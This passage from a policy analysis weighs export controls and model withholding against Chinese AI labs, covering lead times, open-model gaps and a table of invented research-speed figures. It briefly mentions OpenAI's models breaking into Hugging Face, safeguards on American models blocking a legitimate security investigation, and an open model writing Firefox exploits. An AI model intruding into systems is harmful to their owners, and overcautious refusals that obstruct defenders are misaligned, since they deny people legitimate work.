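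An export control on remote access would not add much to these measures. Anthropic already blocks its products in China, and a laboratory that can pass for an ordinary American customer could probably evade a ban on foreigners too. Limiting a new model to vetted partners would work better, since a laboratory would find it harder to get onto a short list under a false name, but the developer would lose nearly all its sales while the limit lasted.

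### What a delay of months is worth

Some critics conclude that controls are futile because the gap is short. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences.

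Withholding a model can push foreign customers toward competitors. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the analyst Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open models, at least on the margin. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models blocked their use in the investigation, according to Axios.

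Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. It thinks Chinese laboratories are close behind largely because they rent or smuggle American chips and distil American models, and that stopping both practices could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The two sides disagree about what causes the gap. If Chinese laboratories would be six months behind whatever the US government did, withholding a model could deny China an equivalent for six months at most, and keeping the control longer would have drawbacks and no benefit. If they depend on American models to keep up, withholding those models would also lengthen the gap. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are consistent with either view.

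Withholding a model that can hack can help even if it gives defenders only a few months' head start. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic reported that Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025. But the exploits that GLM-5.3 produced for Firefox were for flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published in code but not yet delivered to users, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* calls "published-but-unshipped". This delay has become more dangerous now that anyone can download a model like GLM-5.3.

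For AI research, the value of a few months' lead depends on how much models improve in that time. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can do doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If the length doubled every eight months, a model eight months behind could handle tasks half as long, so the gap in ability can grow even as the gap in months shrinks. Mowshowitz makes this point when he writes that "the months are denser now". In the first five months of 2026, the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic improved by as much between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, released ten weeks apart.

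The earlier examples of a growing lead assumed that a rival denied the leader's model had nothing else to use. With an open model available, only the difference between the two tools counts. Suppose that the leader starts six months ahead and its best model makes its research 40 per cent faster (all the figures are invented):

| What the follower can use | Follower's speed | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
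| The leader's model | 1.4 | 6 months |
| A slightly worse open model | 1.3 | 7.2 months |
| A much worse open model | 1.1 | 9.6 months |
| No model | 1 | 10.8 months |

Withholding the model adds 4.8 months to the lead if the follower has no substitute, but only 1.2 months if it has a good one. To gain even that, the leader would have to withhold every new model for the whole year and would lose its foreign sales. The case for withholding would be much stronger if open models were far worse at research than at other work, which makes the lack of a measured gap for AI research more important.
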